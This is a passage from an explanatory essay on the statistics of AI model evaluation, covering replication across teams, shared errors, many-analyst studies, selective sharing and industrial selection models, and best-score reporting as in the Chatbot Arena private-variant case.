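| 3 | 96% | 2% |
| 4 | over 99% | 59% |
| 5 | over 99.9% | 99% |

If ten teams each test a dangerous model with 80% power, about eight should flag it, so only three flags would be strong evidence that the model is harmless. A press release that said "three independent teams found this model dangerous" could be true but misleading if it left out that the other seven teams did not.

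Moonesinghe and colleagues warn that replication doesn't make up for low power. If each team in the example had only 20% power, three or more positive results would still mean an 88% chance that the model is dangerous. The bigger problem is that three or more teams would flag a dangerous model only 32% of the time. Replicated results are also less reliable when true claims are rare. With one true claim for every 10,000 false ones, three or more positive results from ten teams leave less than a 1% chance that the claim is true, even if each team has 80% power.

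Moonesinghe and colleagues also warn about selective reporting, which their calculation leaves out. Suppose teams publish only positive results, and three such results appear. The "three or more" formula gives 96% if ten teams ran the test, but 35% if 50 did, because three or more false alarms are common among 50 teams. A reader who sees only the three publications cannot tell which figure applies. Moonesinghe and colleagues therefore want replication to come with unselective reporting. They generally prefer meta-analysis, which combines the sizes of all the effects, to counting positives. If a few studies find small positive effects and all the others lean the opposite way, the combined effect may be zero.

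Replications have the same weaknesses as the studies they check. In *Replication, Communication, and the Population Dynamics of Scientific Discovery*, McElreath and Smaldino (2015) modelled a population of researchers who keep a tally for each hypothesis, adding one for each published positive result and subtracting one for each negative. In an optimistic scenario, where one in ten new hypotheses was true and studies had 80% power and a 5% false positive rate, most hypotheses with a tally of two were true. In a pessimistic scenario, with one in 1,000 true, 60% power and a 10% false positive rate, a hypothesis needed a tally of at least five before it was more likely to be true than false.

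McElreath and Smaldino also found that hiding failed replications makes the tally less reliable, while hiding the first negative result on a new hypothesis often does no harm and may even help. Most new hypotheses in their model are false, so leaving out the early failures keeps weak ones from being retested and succeeding by chance. Hiding those first results may suit a field searching for discoveries, but it is a poor fit for AI safety testing, where a regulator asks about a particular model and a negative result may be the answer it needs.

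Many isolated findings have failed when other teams repeated the work. *Isolating the sources of pipeline‐variability in group‐level task‐fMRI results* describes how a large collaboration repeated 100 experiments from leading psychology journals. Of the original studies, 97% had reported a positive result, but only 36% of the replications did. Low statistical power in the replications could account for some of the failures, so the gap doesn't directly measure how many of the original findings were false.

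### Teams that share the same mistake

All of these formulas assume that the teams' errors are independent, meaning that one team's mistake does not make another's more likely. If three teams with independent errors each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, all three will be wrong together about once in 8,000 cases (0.05³).

AI evaluators can easily violate this assumption by using the same public benchmark, testing software or language model as a grader. Suppose the three teams share a benchmark, and for 2% of harmless models, its questions have leaked into the training data and make the model look dangerous. All three teams will then be wrong together for at least 2% of harmless models, or 160 times as often as the independent calculation suggests. Adding a fourth team that uses the same benchmark would not bring the rate below 2%.

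A flaw shared by all the teams also limits how much their agreement can prove. In his reply, Ioannidis showed that even as a test's ordinary errors shrink to zero, PPV cannot exceed 1 − u/(R + u), where u is the share of would-be negative results that bias turns positive. With R at 0.25 and a shared flaw that affects 2% of cases, the limit is about 93%, even if 100 teams each run thousands of tasks and agree perfectly.

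A shared flaw is more likely to make several teams wrongly pass a dangerous model when it pushes the model's score towards the threshold. In the earlier example, a grader that missed a fifth of a model's real successes raised the chance of wrongly passing a dangerous model on 200 tasks from 4% to 47%. If three teams each drew their own 200 tasks but used that same grader, all three would pass the model about one time in ten, compared with about once in 15,000 with accurate graders.

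Partly shared errors fall between these extremes. The formula that survey statisticians use for related tasks also works for related teams. If the errors of n teams have an average correlation of ρ, averaging their scores gives about as much precision as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent teams would. If someone commissions reports from ten teams and the correlation is 0.3, the average is about as precise as one from 2.7 independent teams. At that correlation, adding more teams can never raise the figure above 1/ρ, or 3.3.

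Reusing data causes a related problem even when every team is careful. Lazic points out that more than 2,000 publications use data from one Alzheimer's imaging project, and nearly 15,000 use one American health survey. Each group may correct for the tests in its own paper, but nobody corrects for all the tests that all the groups run. Lazic expects that someone will eventually find and report almost every false positive in such data. Public AI benchmarks also let many groups search the same material for something worth reporting.

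Three teams using the same faulty grader would agree as closely as three teams that are right, so agreement alone can't rule out a shared flaw. Only a team that uses a different grader or checks a sample by hand can expose it. But if that team also changes the tasks, prompts and threshold, a disagreement could come from any of these changes. Teams can avoid this problem by swapping one component at a time, for example by having each team's grader mark the other team's transcripts.

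### When teams analyse the same data

Separate teams can reach different conclusions from the same data because each uses its own judgement. Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018), in *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, gave 29 teams the same records of football matches and asked whether referees were more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned players. The data covered 2,053 players and 146,028 player-referee pairs. The teams first worked separately, then commented on one another's methods and could revise their own.

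Twenty teams found a statistically significant link between dark skin and red cards, and nine did not. The teams expressed the effect as an odds ratio, where 1 means no difference and 2 means the odds of a red card are twice as high for players with dark skin. The estimates ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. The teams used 21 different combinations of control variables, such as a player's position, height or league. Neither the analysts' expertise, their prior beliefs, nor other analysts' ratings of their work readily explained the differences.

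The teams disagreed less than the 20–9 split suggests. No team found a significant effect in the opposite direction, and many of the uncertainty intervals overlapped. The two highest estimates had extremely wide intervals, and without them the estimates would range from 0.89 to 1.71. But if the organisers had hired only one of the 29 teams, there would have been about a one in three chance that it found no significant link. The organisers could not have learned from that team's report that most of the other teams would have found one.

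*Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams* (Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar experiment with brain scans of 108 people. Seventy teams each tested nine hypotheses about which brain regions were active during a gambling task, and no two teams used the same sequence of steps. On one hypothesis, 84% of teams reported a significant result, and on three others only about 6% did. On the remaining five, between 21% and 37% did, so someone with a stake in the answer could have found plenty of competent teams on either side. On average across the nine hypotheses, a fifth of the teams disagreed with the majority.

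When Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues pooled the teams' statistical results instead of their yes-or-no verdicts, they found a significant consensus. Yes-or-no verdicts can make a small difference between two analyses look like a contradiction, so pooling the underlying numbers resolves some of the apparent disagreement. But pooling does not remove a mistake that most of the teams make. *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes*, which reuses the results of 55 of the 70 teams, states that this kind of analysis assumes that every team's method is correct.

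The widest disagreement was in a social science study, *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (Breznau, Rinke and colleagues, 2022), in which 73 teams tested whether immigration reduces public support for social policies such as pensions and health care. The organisers tried to keep teams from favouring a particular result. They made every team that finished a co-author, whatever it found, and had the teams submit their analysis plans before running their models.

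The teams that produced numerical results submitted 1,253 statistical models. A little more than half of the estimates were not significantly different from zero, about a quarter were significantly negative and 17% were significantly positive. The teams reached 89 conclusions, because some drew separate conclusions for two measures of immigration. Of the 89, 23 were that the data supported the hypothesis, 54 were that the data did not support it, and 12 were that the data could not test it. Breznau and colleagues recorded 107 common decisions about data and methods, along with the researchers' expertise and attitudes, but these left 95% of the variation in the numerical results unexplained.

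In *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight* (2023), Engzell objected that the teams had tested several hypotheses rather than one. They could choose between measures of immigration, and the survey asked about six areas of policy, from jobs to housing. Immigration might affect support for some of these and not others. In *Reply to Engzell* (2023), Breznau and Rinke answered that they had wanted to recreate a common situation, in which researchers have a stated hypothesis and data that seem suitable for testing it, rather than to find the best test of the hypothesis.

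Engzell's objection weakens the study as evidence that social scientists cannot agree, but it makes the study more relevant to AI evaluation. "Is this model dangerous?" is at least as vague as the question about immigration. Different teams could reasonably test different dangerous tasks, give the model different amounts of help and define success differently, then report opposite answers without any of them making an error. Setting a precise claim before testing begins would remove this source of disagreement, but different analytical choices would still affect the results.

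Teams that analyze the same data also share any chance error in it. If the football records happened by chance to contain too many red cards for players with dark skin, that would have affected all 29 teams' results. It would therefore be a mistake to put Silberzahn and colleagues' 20 positive results into the replication formula as if each of the 29 teams had analyzed a separate set of matches. Many-analyst studies measure the uncertainty that comes from analysts' choices, which the error bars in a single team's report usually leave out.

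When teams collect their own data, their results depend on luck and equipment as well as on those choices. In *How strong is the rhythm of perception?*, several laboratories repeated the same experiment on hearing. The researchers compared the laboratories with the strongest and weakest effects and concluded that teams working alone might have disagreed about whether the original finding held up. They chose these two laboratories after seeing the results, so the comparison exaggerates the typical difference between laboratories, but it does show what a single laboratory could have reported.

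AI evaluation has smaller examples of the same thing, such as METR's two time horizons for Claude Opus 4.6 and the split among Anthropic's chemistry experts over Mythos 5.1. If METR had published only one estimate, or Anthropic had hired only one expert, readers would have seen a single result and could not have known how much it depended on the choice of estimate or expert.

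## Dividing a fixed budget when someone shares results selectively

Sometimes readers see one result out of many because somebody picked it for them. In 1954 the American tobacco industry's research committee sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers a pamphlet that played up research favouring smoking and questioned the rest. In *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018) call this tactic selective sharing, publicising only the favourable results among tests that others ran honestly. In their computer model, for the same total amount of data, selective sharing misleads people more when many small teams collect the data than when a few large teams do. This finding bears directly on how to divide an evaluation budget.

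### How the model works

The scientists in the model are choosing between two options, which could be two medical treatments. Option A is familiar and succeeds half the time. Option B is new, and it is either slightly better than A or worse by the same margin. In fact B is better, with a success rate of, say, 55%, but nobody in the model knows that. Each scientist starts with a random degree of belief in B. Then every round goes as follows:

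1. Each scientist who thinks B is probably better tries it a set number of times, such as ten. The others stick with A, which teaches nobody anything new.
2. The scientists share their results with some or all of their colleagues, and everyone revises their beliefs using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence.
3. Policymakers, who run no tests and start out sceptical of B, hear from some of the scientists and revise their beliefs in the same way.
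4. A propagandist looks through all the scientists' results, picks out those in which B succeeded less than half the time, and passes only these to every policymaker.

A run ends when the scientists all give up on B or are all more than 99% sure of it. Weatherall and colleagues ran each combination of settings 1,000 times. In many of the runs where the scientists got it right, the policymakers became almost certain of the opposite. Nobody had faked or hidden any data. The policymakers drew the correct inference from each result, but they didn't account for how the propagandist had chosen what to send.

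The arithmetic is simple enough to do by hand. If B's true success rate is p, a result with s successes and f failures multiplies a policymaker's odds that B is better by:

(p/(1 − p))^(s − f)

Only the difference between successes and failures affects the odds. At 55%, each extra success multiplies the odds by about 1.22, and each extra failure divides them by the same amount. A team that tries B ten times will average 5.5 successes and 4.5 failures, or one net success.

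Suppose ten teams each try B ten times per round. Each team gets four or fewer successes about 26% of the time, so the propagandist has about 2.6 misleading results to share per round. Together, these results contain an average of 7.9 more failures than successes. A policymaker who follows five teams sees an average of five more successes than failures from them, which is too few to offset the propagandist's results, so the policymaker drifts towards the wrong answer over time. The policymaker would have to follow at least eight teams to drift towards the right one.

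Some of this effect comes from double counting, since a policymaker may hear the same bad result from both the team and the propagandist. Weatherall and colleagues deliberately left this in because repetition makes evidence more persuasive in real life. When they removed it, the propagandist was weaker but the pattern was similar. In the example, a policymaker who ignored repeats would need to follow five teams instead of eight.

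### What makes the propagandist's job easier

The propagandist has more misleading results to share when the difference between the options is small. With ten teams of ten, there are about 2.6 misleading results per round when B succeeds 55% of the time, 1.7 at 60% and 0.5 at 70%.

Small samples also help the person sharing results selectively. Weatherall and colleagues explain this by saying that larger studies produce fewer misleading results, which is true but seems to be only part of the explanation. If each of the ten teams tried B 100 times instead of ten, the number of misleading results would fall from 2.6 to 1.3 per round, but together they would contain 8.2 net failures (failures minus successes), slightly more than before. The teams' own reports would change more, with a policymaker who follows five teams getting 50 net successes from them instead of five. Misleading results practically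 disappear only with much larger samples.

A policymaker who follows every scientist gets more evidence for the truth when there are more scientists, but most people have time to follow only a few. If the number of teams doubles from ten to 20 and a policymaker still follows five, the policymaker still gets five net successes, while the propagandist now has 15.8 net failures to pass on. In the full simulation, adding scientists doesn't always make things worse, because the size of the community also changes how fast the scientists agree. Following more scientists helped policymakers at every setting that Weatherall and colleagues tried.

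A long scientific debate can also do harm when the propagandist sways policymakers more than the scientists do, because each further round of testing then moves policymakers further from the truth. Earlier models, by contrast, had suggested that scientists do better when they take longer to agree, since they are less likely to settle on a wrong answer.

Selective reporting can mislead people even when nobody intends it to. Weatherall and colleagues replaced the propagandist with a journalist who reports one result for each side every round, much as American broadcasting rules required balanced coverage of controversies from 1949 to 1987. With ten teams of ten, the journalist's two results contain about 0.5 net successes on average, compared with two for a random pair and ten for the full set. Policymakers who relied on the journalist still moved towards the truth, but much more slowly.

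### One budget, many teams or few

In the cases so far, adding teams or enlarging samples increased the total amount of data. Weatherall and colleagues also fixed the total at 100 observations per round and divided it among different numbers of scientists. How they divided it made no real difference without a propagandist, and policymakers ended up with accurate beliefs. When there was a propagandist, policymakers' beliefs became less accurate as the studies got smaller.

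The table shows why, assuming a true success rate of 55% and that every team tests B. In every row, the full data average ten net successes per round.

| Teams | Observations per team | Misleading results per round | Net failures in those results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.13 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 50 | 0.39 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 20 | 1.2 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.6 | 7.9 |
| 100 | 1 | 45 | 45 |

A single team of 100 produces a result the propagandist can use in only about one round in seven, while ten teams of ten nearly always produce at least one. In the last row, every failure is a separate "study", and the propagandist would overwhelm even a policymaker who followed all 100 teams.

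But the split doesn't hurt a reader who pools all the results. Suppose the ten teams record 7, 4, 6, 5, 8, 3, 7, 4, 6 and 5 successes. The propagandist can truthfully announce that three independent teams found B worse than A, with 11 successes in 30 attempts. All ten results add up to 55 successes in 100 attempts, which is what one large team would have reported from the same attempts. Bayes' rule uses only the totals, so it doesn't matter who collected which observations. The chance that the pooled total falls below half is 13% in every row of the table.

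A reader who knows how many teams there were can correct for the selection, as with three flags out of ten. Based on the count alone, exactly three low scores are about 2.3 times as likely if B succeeds 55% of the time as if it succeeds 45%. But readers rarely know the number of teams. Weatherall and colleagues suggest that policymakers might learn to adjust for filtered evidence, but leave the method to future work. They also warn that some rules for discounting unreliable sources seem reasonable but can permanently divide people into opposing groups.

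They recommend putting a fixed research budget into a few very high-powered studies instead of many small grants. They also recommend that small teams combine their results before publishing, so that a propagandist can't circulate a single result on its own.

Evidence from medicine gives the second option some support. *Finding Alternatives to the Dogma of Power Based Sample Size Calculation* uses simulations to compare one conventional trial with a group of fixed-size trials that researchers planned from the start to pool. On average, the two approaches had the same precision, power and false positive rate, and the pooled trials did not need more patients. Teams would have to commit to pooling before seeing their results, because otherwise a team with a striking result could back out and publish alone.

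### When the propagandist runs its own tests

Companies can also pay for studies themselves and publish only the ones they like. Weatherall and colleagues call this biased production. In this version of the model, the propagandist runs the same kind of test as the honest scientists and doesn't fake anything, but doesn't publish the unwelcome results.

Under biased production, adding independent scientists always improved policymakers' beliefs in the model. The propagandist's supply of results depends only on its own budget, so another independent team adds only honest evidence. The effect was the opposite under selective sharing, because every new team gave the propagandist more results to choose from.

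The propagandist does best by dividing its own budget into the smallest studies possible. Suppose it can afford 1,000 observations of B, which has a true success rate of 55%. If it runs one study of 1,000, the chance that B succeeds less than half the time is only about 1 in 1,500, so it will almost never have anything to publish. If it runs 100 studies of ten, B will succeed less than half the time in about 26 of them. If it runs 1,000 studies of one observation each, it can publish about 450 failures and hide about 550 successes, so policymakers will see only failures. No real journal would accept a study of one patient, so in practice the propagandist would choose the smallest study that its audience still takes seriously.

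Selective sharing is hard to detect from outside. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) discusses a paper by Facebook employees that reported a large drop in hate speech after the company banned several key accounts. Hate speech had been a problem on the platform since its beginning, and Bak-Coleman and colleagues expect that the company had already tried other measures, but they know of no published research by Facebook on measures that failed. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the bans were the first attempt or the first that seemed to work, though Bak-Coleman and colleagues think the latter is more likely.

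Weatherall and colleagues find that a propagandist often does better by selectively sharing other people's studies than by producing its own, especially when the scientific community is large and each study is small. Ten small teams produce 2.6 misleading results per round without the propagandist's help. To produce as many itself, the propagandist would have to run 100 observations per round, as many as the whole community. Its own studies would also carry its name, which gives readers a reason to ignore them.

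### Does the argument carry over to AI evaluation?

In an earlier example, a dangerous model succeeded at 25% of dangerous tasks, and evaluators counted any score below 20% as safe. Suppose a funder can pay for 200 independent tasks. If ten teams each run 20, an average of about 2.3 teams will wrongly pass the model, and the developer can truthfully say that independent evaluators found it safe. If one team runs all 200, it will wrongly pass the model about one time in 25. Using one team would also give a campaign group fewer results to choose from if it were looking for a false alarm about a harmless model.

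This looks like a good reason to fund fewer, larger evaluation teams. It depends on four premises:

- Readers follow only some of the teams, or hear about them from someone with an interest in the result.
- The teams publish separately.
- Their results go wrong by chance and not through bias.
- The total budget is fixed, so adding a team means smaller samples.

It also depends on trusting the model. O'Connor and Weatherall (2019), in *False Beliefs and the Social Structure of Science*, say that results from models like theirs should be taken with "a grain of salt" and supplemented with historical and empirical work, because factors the models leave out could cancel or change the effects. The arithmetic of misleading results is secure, but it is much less certain how closely actual officials resemble the model's policymakers.

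The premise about attention holds up well for the general public. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), outside auditors' findings most commonly reach readers through system cards and related publications. The cards frequently mention third-party evaluators only in the abstract, with little about their methods. The developer then decides what most people hear about outside tests of its own model, which puts it close to the propagandist's position. Evaluators such as METR and Irregular sometimes publish more details themselves. A regulator with a staff can also read all ten reports, which makes the argument much weaker in that case.

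Evaluators often publish separately, but they can choose to publish together. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) gathered 248 sources that reported evaluations of models after their release, and 211 of these came entirely from third parties. Those 211 covered many different models and questions rather than repeating one test, but they would still give an interested party many results to choose from. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025) describes a joint test of AI agents by government evaluators. Three members of the network ran the cybersecurity part, and the network published the results of the whole exercise together.

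The premise that errors come from chance is the weakest of the four. A coding agent's score depends on its scaffold as well as its model, and evaluators choose different scaffolds. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) compares entries on the public leaderboard of SWE-bench, a set of real software problems. For models that appeared with at least two scaffolds, the median gap between the best and worst scores was 15.6 percentage points. Repeat submissions of the same model and scaffold differed by a median of 5.4 points. With 500 tasks, the standard error of a single score is only about two points, so luck in the choice of tasks can't explain gaps this large.

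These figures are not a controlled comparison, because some teams put more work into their entries than others and the scaffolds changed over time. In one case, three submissions of nominally the same model and scaffold solved 198, 277 and 314 of the 500 tasks. Even so, hiring only one of these teams and giving it ten times as many tasks would mostly measure that team's setup more precisely.

The choice of scaffold affects model rankings more on some benchmarks than on others. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measures whether different scaffolds rank the same models in similar order on the same tasks, with higher values meaning closer agreement. The estimate was 0.85 for CORE-Bench Hard but only 0.15 for OnlineMind2Web, though the second figure is very uncertain. When the goal is to evaluate the underlying model, the paper recommends testing with several scaffolds and reporting how much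 the conclusions change.

Medical researchers have found a similar limit to the single large study. *Obtaining evidence by a single well-powered trial or several modestly powered trials* considers a treatment that has no effect on average but whose true effect varies somewhat from trial to trial. Even when this variation was low, a single trial with the usual 80% or 90% power had a false positive rate more than ten times the intended rate. A pooled analysis of several smaller trials had the intended rate. Selective publication raised the error rates for both approaches, but they still tended to be lower for the several smaller trials.

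That last finding seems to contradict Weatherall and colleagues because its reader combines the published trials in a formal analysis, while theirs follows a few teams and takes in whatever a propagandist adds.

The example with B shows how these two effects pull against each other. Suppose each team's method shifts the success rate it measures, with a standard deviation of five points, and that the shifts cancel out on average across teams. The chance that one team of 100 scores below half rises from 13% to about 22%. For ten teams of ten that pool their results, it rises only to about 14%, because most of the shifts cancel. But if the ten teams publish separately, a propagandist still gets about 2.7 misleading results per round from them, compared with 0.22 from the single large team. So when methods differ, the best arrangement is several teams that agree in advance to pool. (If the teams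 all share the same bias, pooling does not help, as with a shared faulty grader.)

A fixed budget mostly favours larger teams because each team has to set up and check its own test, a step the model leaves out. At METR, this work takes far longer than the runs themselves. If it uses as much of the budget as five attempts, a budget of 100 attempts leaves 95 for a single team but only 50 in total for ten teams. Even a reader who pools all the results then has less information from ten teams than from one.

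New teams often bring their own money, however. If a charity pays for an eleventh evaluator, the other teams' samples don't shrink, and readers who pool all the results are better off. Readers who have time for only a few reports may be worse off, because an interested party has more results to choose from, including any that are misleading by chance. It would be better to ask the eleventh team to publish jointly with the others than to turn the money down.

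The argument justifies larger teams when results come out one at a time and most readers see only a selection. It doesn't justify relying on one team, because whoever picks that team also picks the only method used.

### Funding honest researchers whose methods suit the funder

The choice of research method had grim consequences in heart medicine. In the 1970s, cardiologists suspected that drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats might prevent heart attacks. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) describes their disagreement over how to test this. A group around the Harvard professor Bernard Lown wanted to count deaths, which takes years and is expensive. Other researchers, notably Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle, measured whether the drugs made the heartbeat more regular, which takes days or weeks.

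Drug companies funded the researchers who measured heartbeats. Those researchers published prolifically, wrote textbooks and sat on government advisory panels, and their method became standard. When one researcher, Winkle, began to worry about deadly side effects and to test the drugs more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts. In 1989 a large randomised trial that counted deaths found that the drugs made patients more likely to die. By then the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people, and perhaps hundreds of thousands.

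Holman and Bruner call this industrial selection. The companies' funding changed how much work each side could do, so they didn't need to corrupt anybody. Morganroth held the same views before and after he took industry money, and many industry-funded researchers played leading roles in the trial that exposed the danger.

To check that this could happen without even unconscious bias, Holman and Bruner built a model related to the one with the propagandist. It has 20 researchers testing a drug. Giving the drug succeeds 45% of the time, and withholding it succeeds 50% of the time. Each researcher has a method that makes the drug look somewhat better or worse than it is, and never changes that method in response to money. A company funds only the researchers whose methods make the drug look better than it is by more than a set margin, and funded researchers run more trials. Occasionally a researcher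 leaves, and a newcomer arrives and copies the method of someone already there. Newcomers are more likely to copy researchers who run more trials.

In the simulations, researchers without funding run 50 to 100 trials per round, with an average of 75. The larger of the two funding levels adds 100 trials. If half the researchers received it, they would produce about 70% of the data and train about 70% of the newcomers, and their share would then keep growing. Even modest funding made the community less likely to settle on the truth, and more funding lowered that likelihood further. When all the researchers used equally accurate methods, the company had no basis for choosing among them, and its funding did no harm.

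Public funding can make the problem worse. When Holman and Bruner added an independent agency to their model to support the most productive researchers, the agency mostly rewarded people whom the company had already made productive. Beliefs improved only when the agency ignored industry-funded work in judging productivity, which requires knowing who funded each piece of work.

The company in this model knows exactly how each researcher's method leans before it spends anything. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023) thought the result might depend on this assumption. In *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, they model a company that starts out knowing nothing about 100 scientists. It funds different people, sees what they find and gradually shifts its money towards those with welcome results. To their surprise, the company could still disrupt the scientific consensus, and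 could reverse it if the scientists' methods varied enough.

They also added a second funder that chose scientists at random. This made the company's job harder, though in some runs the community still never fully agreed on the truth. The model may overstate the danger because it assumes the company can afford to fund any number of scientists, which is unrealistic even for a technology company.

These results complicate the usual advice to seek a variety of methods. Variety protects readers who see and combine all the results, because the different biases partly cancel, but it also gives a funder with a stake in the outcome more to choose from. AI evaluators differ in how hard they push a model to show its abilities. Suppose a developer can choose between two honest evaluators, one skilled at this and the other using the clumsy prompts described earlier. If it hires the second, giving that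 team the whole budget makes false reassurance almost certain, even though nobody involved has been dishonest. The case for larger teams therefore depends heavily on who chooses them, which depends on how funders and regulators arrange payment.

People can reasonably disagree about whether a particular case involved industrial selection. Zocalo Public Square's *How Powerful Interests Use Science to Sway Public Opinion* recounts a dispute over a 1960s review that the sugar industry paid Harvard doctors to write. The review played down the risks of sugar and emphasised those of fat, and the payment looked like a scandal when it came to light in 2016. Two historians replied that the doctors had already blamed fat for heart disease, and that the main scientist on the other side took money from the dairy and egg industries. Both accounts can be true, because the sugar industry may have paid the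 doctors to write what they already believed.

Funders can also choose which question gets studied. *Industrial Distraction* (O'Connor and Freeborn, 2025) analyses how companies fund and share research that is accurate and often of high quality but still misleads people about something important. Weatherall and colleagues mention one such case, in which the tobacco industry's research council supported Wilhelm Hueper, a respected asbestos researcher. He showed convincingly that asbestos causes lung cancer, and the industry wanted his work because it gave people something other than cigarettes to blame. An AI developer could likewise pay for an excellent evaluation of a risk its model doesn't pose, and a larger sample would make that evaluation more impressive without making it less misleading.

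## Testing many times and reporting the best result

A developer that wants a flattering result can run many tests itself and publish the best score, without having to find an evaluator whose methods suit it. Reporting only the favourable results of one's own tests is called selective disclosure. The propagandist in Weatherall and colleagues' model did this with its small studies. AI developers can do it far more cheaply than drug companies, since another benchmark run may cost only a few hundred dollars.

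### What counts as selective disclosure

Selective disclosure differs from fraud because every published number is real. If a developer runs a benchmark ten times, scores between 60% and 65%, and announces 65%, anyone with access to its records could confirm the 65%. The announcement misleads because readers assume the score is typical.

Ordinary development also involves a lot of unpublished testing. Engineers compare many versions of a model and discard most of them, and nobody expects them to publish every score. This does no harm if the score they publish comes from a new test that they didn't use to choose the final version. Publishing the score that led them to choose that version is selective disclosure.

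Training on the test questions is a separate problem because it changes the model, which selective disclosure need not do. Rerunning the test often reveals a lucky score, but it doesn't reveal contamination because a contaminated model will score just as well again.

A tester has many ways to produce another score:

- use a different version of the model
- reword the prompt
- change the tools or the scaffold
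- allow more attempts at each task
- switch to a different grader, or a more lenient one
- report only a subset of the tasks, perhaps after dropping some as faulty
- stop collecting data at a convenient moment

A tester who can choose among three prompts, two scaffolds, two graders and two rules for faulty tasks has 24 possible scores to report. Testers can also get a favorable result without running extra tests, by choosing when to stop. Suppose a tester compares two equally good models, checks the results after each fifth of the data, and stops at the first difference that is significant at the 5% level. The tester will wrongly declare one model better about 14% of the time.

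Most of these choices can be justified, so outsiders can rarely tell whether an evaluator made one for a good reason or because it raised the score. Reiter (2025) describes a case in which OpenAI reported much higher SWE-bench Verified scores for its o1 model than Alejandro Cuadron got when he ran the benchmark himself. Reiter calls this gaming but allows that OpenAI could perhaps justify its changes to the test. The gap doesn't prove that OpenAI tried several set-ups and picked the best, but it means nobody could fairly compare o1's score with scores from other set-ups.

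### How much the best score gains

Suppose a developer tests ten identical copies of a model, and each score has standard error s. The scores differ only by luck, and on average they are right. But the highest of the ten exceeds the model's true score by about 1.5s on average, and the highest of 27 would exceed it by about 2s.

This is because one lucky score is enough to produce a high maximum. If each score has probability F(x) of falling below a value x, all N scores fall below it with probability F(x)ᴺ, which shrinks as N grows. The table shows the average gain when scores follow a bell curve, for a model that succeeds half the time and faces new tasks in every test.

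| Scores to choose from | Gain in standard errors | Gain with 100 tasks per test (points) | With 400 tasks | With 1,600 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.8 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 5.8 | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 7.7 | 3.8 | 1.9 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 10.0 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 11.2 | 5.6 | 2.8 |

When a developer tests a model many times and reports only the best score, most of the gain comes from the first few tries. The gain is proportional to the score's standard error, s, so using four times as many tasks halves both.

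If the developer repeats the same tasks, only noise between runs separates the best score from the average. Bjarnason and colleagues found a standard deviation of 1.5 points for coding agents, at which the best of ten runs would score about 2.3 points above the average run.

### The Chatbot Arena study

The best-documented case of selective disclosure in AI comes from Chatbot Arena, a website that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started in 2023. Visitors type a request, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Arena converts the results of these matchups, or "battles", into scores. A model 100 points ahead of another should win about 64% of their battles, and one 50 points ahead about 57%.

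*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Arena let some developers test several unreleased variants of a model under code names and then publish only the score of the one they released. The study used records of 2 million battles and 243 models from 42 providers.

The public records left out these private tests, so from January to March 2025 Singh and colleagues used a script to collect 5,864 battles from the site, asking each anonymous model to identify itself. They traced ten private variants to Google, seven to Amazon and 27 to Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models. Meta had 16 more on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images. The researchers found no private variants from academic laboratories.

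These counts are approximate, because models' answers about who made them are sometimes wrong. Several of Arena's own experimental systems answered that they were ChatGPT. The three months also coincided with Meta's preparations for a launch, so other companies may have tested just as many variants at other times. Singh and colleagues never saw the private scores, so they could not measure how much Meta gained.

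They estimated the possible gain by simulation instead. In their summary of findings, the gain is about 100 points for ten variants, but in the main text of the revised paper it is about 50 points for 20. The two figures depend on very different spreads in the variants' measured scores. The first would require a standard deviation of about 65 points, and the second only about 27. Chance variation in the votes explains little of either gain. With 3,000 votes, the standard error of an Arena score is about 6.3 points, so the best of ten identical models would gain about ten points, and the best of 27 would gain about 13.

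Singh and colleagues also tried private testing on the live site. They entered two identical copies of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling the organisers they were the same. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. Judging by the published error bars, chance easily explains the 17-point gap between the copies. The 38-point gap is about 2.2 times its standard error, so the two variants probably did differ in quality, though one pair is weak evidence of how much variants usually differ.

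Several of the researchers, including the first author, worked at Cohere, which makes the Aya models and competes with Meta and Google on the leaderboard. The study grew out of Cohere's complaint to the organisers in November 2024 that one of its models appeared in too few battles. Singh and colleagues disclose all this. These ties gave them a reason to look for favouritism towards larger rivals, but the organisers' published reply doesn't dispute the count of 27.

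### A lucky score or a better model

When a developer tests 27 variants and picks the highest-scoring one, that variant is usually both somewhat better than the others and somewhat lucky.

An example in Singh and colleagues' appendix makes it possible to separate the two. Suppose a developer tests 50 variants whose true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, and each gets 3,000 votes. The variances add, so the measured scores have a standard deviation of about 21 points, and the best of the 50 scores about 47 points above the average variant. (Singh and colleagues give 56, using an approximation that runs high.) The real share of that gain is:

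true variance / (true variance + noise variance) = 400 / (400 + 40) ≈ 91%

So the winning variant really is about 43 points better than the average one, and only about another four points of its measured lead are luck. If new visitors vote on the winner, the four points will disappear and the 43 will remain. Most of the gain is therefore an accurate measurement of the model that the developer chose. Singh and colleagues call the whole gain a bias and stress that it never vanishes, however many votes come in, which is true when the winner is compared with an average variant.

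Even the real part of the gain can mislead readers, because the public may never get the winning variant. Willison (2025) quotes a statement from Arena that the Llama 4 model on its leaderboard was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and that Meta should have made this clearer. Arena then added the downloadable version as a separate entry.

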